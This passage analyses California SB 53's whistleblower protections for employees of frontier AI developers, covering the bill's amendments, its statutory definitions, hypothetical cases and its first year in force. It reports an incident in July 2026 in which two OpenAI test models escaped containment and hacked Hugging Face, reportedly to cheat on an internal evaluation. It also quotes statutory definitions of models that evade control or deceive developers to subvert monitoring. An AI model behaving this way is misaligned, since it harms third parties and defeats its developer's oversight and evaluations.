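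In other respects the March version was better for employees than SB 1047. It protected reports to federal authorities and to colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem, as well as to the Attorney General. It also adopted the two-step burden of proof from section 1102.6 and let courts award attorney's fees to employees who won. It covered reports of a "critical risk," meaning a foreseeable and material risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a weapon or a cyberattack. It also covered reports that the developer had made false or misleading statements about how it managed such risks.

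After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier AI led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Its final report, published on 17 June 2025, pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and suggested that lawmakers "may consider" protecting whistleblowers' reports on a broader range of conduct. The panel recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties for "stronger accountability benefits," according to the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet that investigated how SB 53 changed. The report did not endorse any bill.

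Wiener then expanded SB 53 to include the transparency duties. In a press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, his office said that the bill would protect both employees and contractors who revealed evidence of critical risk or of violations. The March version already covered contractors who worked on risk, but the July version added a rule for outside organizations that helped a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk. As the committee described it, a developer could not use a policy or contract to stop such an organization or its staff from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. The committee's description mentions retaliation only in connection with employees, so a testing firm that made a report could still have lost its next contract.

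The July version also extended protection to reports to the employee's own superiors and to reports of violations of the new transparency duties.

### The amendments of September 2025

Between 2 and 5 September, the San Francisco Public Press found, amendments replaced dozens of lines in SB 53 with wording that restricted the whistleblower protections. The new term "covered employee" meant an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors, unpaid advisers and most ordinary staff were gone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of 11 September, noted that the protections no longer reached third parties "such as red-teamers or auditors." (Red-teamers are testers who attack a model to find out what harm it can do.)

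The amendments also narrowed what a protected report could be about. The July text required an employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk. Under the September text, the employee had to have reasonable cause to believe that the activities posed a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" resulting from such a risk. New York's general whistleblower law uses a similar phrase but does not require the danger to be catastrophic. The list of recipients shrank slightly, because a colleague with authority to investigate now had to be a covered employee too.

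The September version, however, extended the ban on retaliation to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The July version had applied only to large developers, and the committee had proposed that month to exclude companies with annual revenue of $100 million or less. Under the September version, only large frontier developers had to provide an anonymous internal channel.

### The argument over narrowing the bill

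Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, defended the narrower version to the San Francisco Public Press. Gandhi said if too many people had access to the protections, many more might use them "in an unfair way to the companies." He also said Encode took seriously developers' wish to protect trade secrets and to avoid being dragged into disputes by whistleblowers.

The point about trade secrets is weak, because no version of either bill protected disclosures to the press or the public. Saunders and Kokotajlo had praised SB 1047 for protecting intellectual property by covering only disclosures to government officials. SB 53 also exempts whistleblower reports to the Attorney General from the state's public records law. The worry about misuse is stronger. Protecting more people lets more of them threaten a lawsuit when they lose their jobs, and even an unfounded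 lawsuit can be expensive and embarrassing. But the reasonable cause requirement and the same-decision defense already limit such claims.

Business groups wanted to go further. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet told the committee that SB 53 rewrote "already robust whistleblower protections for just one industry." They argued that existing law is clear about what it covers because it protects reports of illegal conduct, whereas researchers may disagree about what counts as a danger. This is a reasonable objection to vague wording. They also claimed that existing law already covers AI safety, which is wrong for dangers that break no law. They cited section 6310 of the Labor Code, which concerns working conditions, and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. According to Broad-Cavanagh, who works at a law firm for whistleblowers, that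 act applies only to publicly traded companies and certain subsidiaries, and covers specific misconduct such as fraud.

Some early supporters of SB 53 were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that the narrower definition threatened transparency in an industry with little regulation. She argued that the broadest definition best protects both whistleblowers and the people the technology affects. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, had expected "fairly broad and fairly standard" protections and complained that the final version covered only certain people in certain parts of a company.

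The critics have the better argument on contractors. According to the newspaper, contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and an outside tester may be the first person to see a model do something dangerous. If the Legislature feared too many claims, it could have kept the July rule against gag clauses, because that rule did not appear to let outside firms sue over a lost contract.

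Nobody has established publicly who asked for the September changes. The committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns," and Gandhi said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders might do by revealing proprietary information. Wiener's office acknowledged discussions with TechNet and said Anthropic, which later endorsed the bill, had provided "technical assistance." None of these statements links a particular company to the new definition. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and a spokesperson declined to name those involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, relying on an exemption that allowed but did not require it to withhold them.

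Neither bill would have fully solved the problem that Saunders described to the Senate. OpenAI's exit agreements restricted public criticism, but SB 1047 protected only reports to officials, and SB 53 only reports to officials or people inside the company.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | Employees of developers and their contractors; corporate officers; contractors and unpaid advisers working on the risk of critical harm | Employees and contractors of large developers; outside organizations working on catastrophic risk and their staff (protected from gag clauses) | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
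| Subject matter | Breach of the bill's safety requirements; unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if no law is broken | Catastrophic risk; breach of the transparency duties | Specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk; breach of the transparency duties |
| Recipients | Attorney General; Labor Commissioner | Attorney General; federal authorities; the employee's superiors; employees with authority to investigate, discover or correct the issue. For outside organizations: Attorney General, federal authorities or the developer | Attorney General; federal authorities; the employee's superiors; other covered employees with authority to investigate, discover or correct the issue |

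## What does SB 53 give a worker at a frontier AI developer, and where does it stop?

SB 53 imposes transparency duties on frontier AI developers, and any of their employees can report a breach of those duties under section 1102.5. It also lets covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, report a catastrophic risk even if no law has been broken.

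### What any employee can report

SB 53's transparency duties are in the Business and Professions Code. Some apply to every frontier developer, and others only to large ones, which together with their affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year | Large developers |
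| Publish a basic report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers |
| Add summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement to that report | Large developers |
| Send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of models, normally every three months | Large developers |
| Report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | All frontier developers |
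| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers |
| Make no such statement about compliance with the framework | Large developers |

A breach of any of these duties violates state law, so section 1102.5 protects an employee who reasonably suspects a breach and reports it to a listed recipient. The duty to follow the framework matters most because, before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy usually broke no law. Now the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that does so.

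*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the first public accusation of this kind, made in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were necessary only for models that can also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, read the framework and did not find it ambiguous.

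An OpenAI engineer who made the same accusation to a manager would have a strong claim to protection, even if OpenAI's reading is correct. The engineer could cite a statute, and at least one outside lawyer has read the framework as the engineer did.

But this protection depends on what the framework promises. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address and leaves most of the content to the company. The company may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the requirement as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework, so their employees have fewer breaches to report.

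### What only covered employees can report

Covered employees may also report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that the developer's activities create through a catastrophic risk. Under section 1107 of the Labor Code, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a foundation model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The risk can arise when a frontier developer develops, stores, uses or deploys the model. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. It does not have to reach the 10^26 threshold.) The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

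- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information publicly accessible in a similar form outside foundation models, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

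Because the danger must be to public health or safety, a purely financial disaster may not qualify. An autonomous model that could steal $2 billion from banks poses a catastrophic risk, but the developer could argue that it endangers nobody's health or safety.

The definition of a covered employee depends on a separate term, "critical safety incident," which means any of these events:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs), or their modification or theft, that results in death, injury or property damage
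- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

The transparency duties use a slightly narrower version, in which stolen weights count only if someone dies or suffers an injury.

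### How section 1107.1 works

*California § 1107.1* (2025) allows a covered employee to report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information reveals either the danger described above or a breach of the transparency duties. Covered employees may also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline.

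The statute does not define "federal authority." In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) doubts whether the term includes members of Congress and asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The second question matters little, since the US Attorney General is a federal authority anyway.

A frontier developer may not adopt or enforce a policy or contract that prevents covered employees from making these reports. It also may not enter into a contract that prevents them from making a report protected by section 1102.5. The statute does not expressly declare such terms void, but a developer would break the law by enforcing a ban on reporting catastrophic risks.

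Developers must tell covered employees about their rights. They can either keep a notice posted in the workplace and send equivalent notices to new and remote staff, or give every covered employee a written notice once a year and obtain an acknowledgment.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the reporting employee monthly and report to officers and directors quarterly, as SB 1047 would have required.

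A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue under the same two-step burden of proof as in section 1102.6, and the court may award attorney's fees to a successful plaintiff. The employee can also ask for an injunction while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the injunction, but the developer can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

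Luskin notes that section 1107.1 does not specify damages or back pay, and that SB 53 leaves arbitration agreements in place. An employee who has signed one may have to take the dispute to a private arbitrator. SB 53 does preserve remedies under other laws, so employees who also suspect a legal violation have reason to add a claim under section 1102.5.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the reports received from covered employees.

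### The same warning from two employees

Suppose a large developer is testing an unreleased model, and it gives testers accurate instructions for making a nerve agent, including steps that no public source contains. A safety researcher who runs the tests emails her manager that the company should not release the model because someone could use it to kill hundreds of people. A product engineer who works on the subscription page sees the results and sends his own manager the same warning. The company fires both of them.

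Section 1107.1 protects the researcher because assessing this kind of risk is her job, the law allows her to report it to her manager, and the statute's list of risks includes expert-level help with a chemical weapon. She does not have to prove that an attack would happen or how many people it would kill. A risk from an unreleased model can also count, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers development, storage and use as well as deployment.

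The engineer is probably not a covered employee, so he has to rely on section 1102.5, but his email does not mention or imply a violation of law. He would be in a much better position if he had also written that staff were already using the model widely without the safety review that the company's framework promises, because that would be a suspected breach of the transparency duties. A prediction that the company will skip the review next month would help him less because the law on future violations is unsettled.

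The result would also change if the engineer built the filters that stop the model from answering dangerous questions, because he could then argue that he is responsible for "addressing" the risk, whatever his job title.

### Reporting the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped a secure environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. They were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself disclosed the hack. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Politico found the hack fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules.

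The statute largely supports Politico's conclusion, because nobody is known to have died or been injured. But its definition of a critical safety incident also includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls. The hack could qualify on that basis if the models deceived OpenAI and their behavior showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Suppose an OpenAI employee had reported the hack to the Attorney General before the company made it public. If the employee worked on containing models, section 1107.1 would probably apply. The models had evaded control and carried out a cyberattack, both of which are on the statutory list. The employee would still need reasonable cause to believe that a similar escape could cause catastrophic harm, for instance by disabling hospitals.

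Any other employee would have to suspect a violation. Possible violations include the missing incident report, a failure to follow the parts of OpenAI's framework on internal use, and unauthorized access to computers under federal and California law. It is doubtful that OpenAI broke the computer access laws, because they generally require a person to act knowingly or intentionally, but an employee without legal training could reasonably suspect that it had.

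Whether an employee is protected could depend on whom they tell. An employee who warned only Hugging Face would have no protection under either section, even though Hugging Face was the victim and most urgently needed to know.

### Does harm have to happen first?

The San Francisco Public Press reported that SB 53 protects employees only if a safety problem has already caused injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe. The newspaper's comparison of whistleblower laws lists SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs. When it asked Senator Wiener about this, he said he thought the protection applied "before or after."

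Wiener was right, because section 1107.1(a)(1) covers activities that "pose" a danger, and a catastrophic risk is by definition something that could happen in the future. The four critical safety incidents help determine who is a covered employee under section 1107.1. A researcher responsible for handling the risk of such incidents qualifies even if none has ever happened. The newspaper mistook the four incidents for a list of what employees may report. Luskin makes a similar mistake in objecting that employees should not have to wait for such an incident before reporting a concern.

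The criticism applies better to the companies' own reporting duties. Most critical safety incidents involve harm that has already occurred, so a developer that discovers a serious new risk in a released model may not have to report the details to the state. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that this leaves employees to warn the public authorities, at the risk of losing their jobs.

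### Other criticisms

It is unclear who counts as a "covered employee." The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes a broad reading that includes anyone with some responsibility for information security, and a narrow one limited to safety staff who work on catastrophic risks. The text of SB 53 better supports the broad reading, because it treats theft of model weights that causes property damage as a critical safety incident and directs courts to interpret the law liberally. Still, a court is unlikely to include nearly everyone at a company after legislators deliberately removed most ordinary staff from the bill.

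The coverage is narrower than some legal guidance suggests. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide for lawyers, gives the example of an engineer who reports that an AI system running a power grid could overload transformers and cause over $1 billion in damage. Section 1107.1 applies only if the engineer's job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. Even then, a faulty output counts as a catastrophic risk only if the system is also evading control or committing an autonomous attack or crime.

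The thresholds exclude some grave dangers. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths is too small to qualify, and a model that could kill hundreds of people in separate incidents may not qualify either. A cyberattack that humans direct doesn't qualify, however large it is. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe that a risk is large enough, so Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy overstated the burden when she told the San Francisco Public Press that they would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. But an employee may not know if a court would accept their estimate, and that uncertainty alone could discourage a report.

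An employee may use a large developer's anonymous internal channel based on a good faith belief, but section 1107.1 prohibits retaliation only if the employee had reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who sincerely but unreasonably fears a catastrophe can therefore use the channel properly and still lose their job if the company discovers who they are. The Institute for Law & AI adds that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

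The institute puts the maximum fine for retaliating against a whistleblower at $10,000, while the $1 million maximum applies to breaches of the transparency duties. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the threat of an injunction or a large damages award is a stronger deterrent.

Neither section 1107.1 nor section 1102.5 protects an employee who goes public, even if the danger is imminent and the authorities have ignored a report. The authorities may well ignore a report, because the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act against a danger that breaks no law. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that Koch founded, in which no respondent from a frontier developer was confident that the government would understand and act on their concerns.

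Covered employees also risk liability for disclosing trade secrets. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), people are immune from trade-secret liability when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who sends the Attorney General confidential test results about a lawful but catastrophic risk does not have that immunity. Section 1107.1 helps because it contains no trade-secret exception and bars contracts that prevent such a report. It does not expressly protect the researcher from a trade-secret lawsuit, although she could argue that the lawsuit is retaliation.

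### The law's first year

It is still hard to say which companies qualify, because developers do not always publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. A few days later, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, also named Google and Anthropic. Anthropic has called itself a frontier developer and published a framework to comply with SB 53. xAI is very likely a large developer now, because the revenue test includes the revenue of its owner, SpaceX.

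*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still treated the choice of companies as an open question in November. California's Department of Technology must assess the definitions and recommend any changes by 1 January 2027.

SB 53 requires large developers to have an internal reporting channel but doesn't require them to publish its rules. OpenAI was the first major AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* The current version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), is broader than the law in several ways. It covers contractors, allows anyone to raise a good faith concern about harm from the company's AI, and tells staff they can report potentially catastrophic safety issues to the Attorney General's hotline. It also lists Congress among the outside authorities they may contact.

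In its policy, OpenAI promises to tell a person who raises a safety concern when its review has ended, but does not mention the monthly updates that SB 53 requires for covered employees. AIWI warns that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they explicitly grant those rights and the employment contract does not disclaim them.

Anthropic has published a narrower policy that covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework. That framework is separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published for SB 53. Other misconduct falls under policies that were not public at the time of AIWI's review. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an undated comparison, found no public policy at xAI, Meta or Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), completed shortly before SB 53 took effect,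 gave Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each just under 5 out of 10, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0.

No lawsuit under section 1107.1 appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of how often employees have used the law, because internal reports and calls to the Attorney General are normally confidential. The Attorney General's office declined to tell Nolan whether it was investigating the accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex.

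In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. The proposal, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, does not mention whistleblowers, but it would help them if enacted, because any employee could then report a failure to monitor as a violation of law. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the added costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but the safeguards might still be necessary.

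The main AI bills of the 2026 legislative session do not appear to have changed sections 1107 to 1107.2. Two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, created a framework for independent AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Newsom also signed SB 947, which restricts employers' use of automated systems in disciplinary decisions. It forbids employers to use such a system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). That could help a whistleblower whose employer uses software to identify workers likely to complain.

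The federal government could override SB 53. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations, the San Francisco Public Press reported. The order cannot repeal a state law, but a court could strike SB 53 down or Congress could preempt it. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. If federal law displaced only the transparency duties, section 1102.5 would survive but would no longer cover most of the AI-specific violations that employees can now report.
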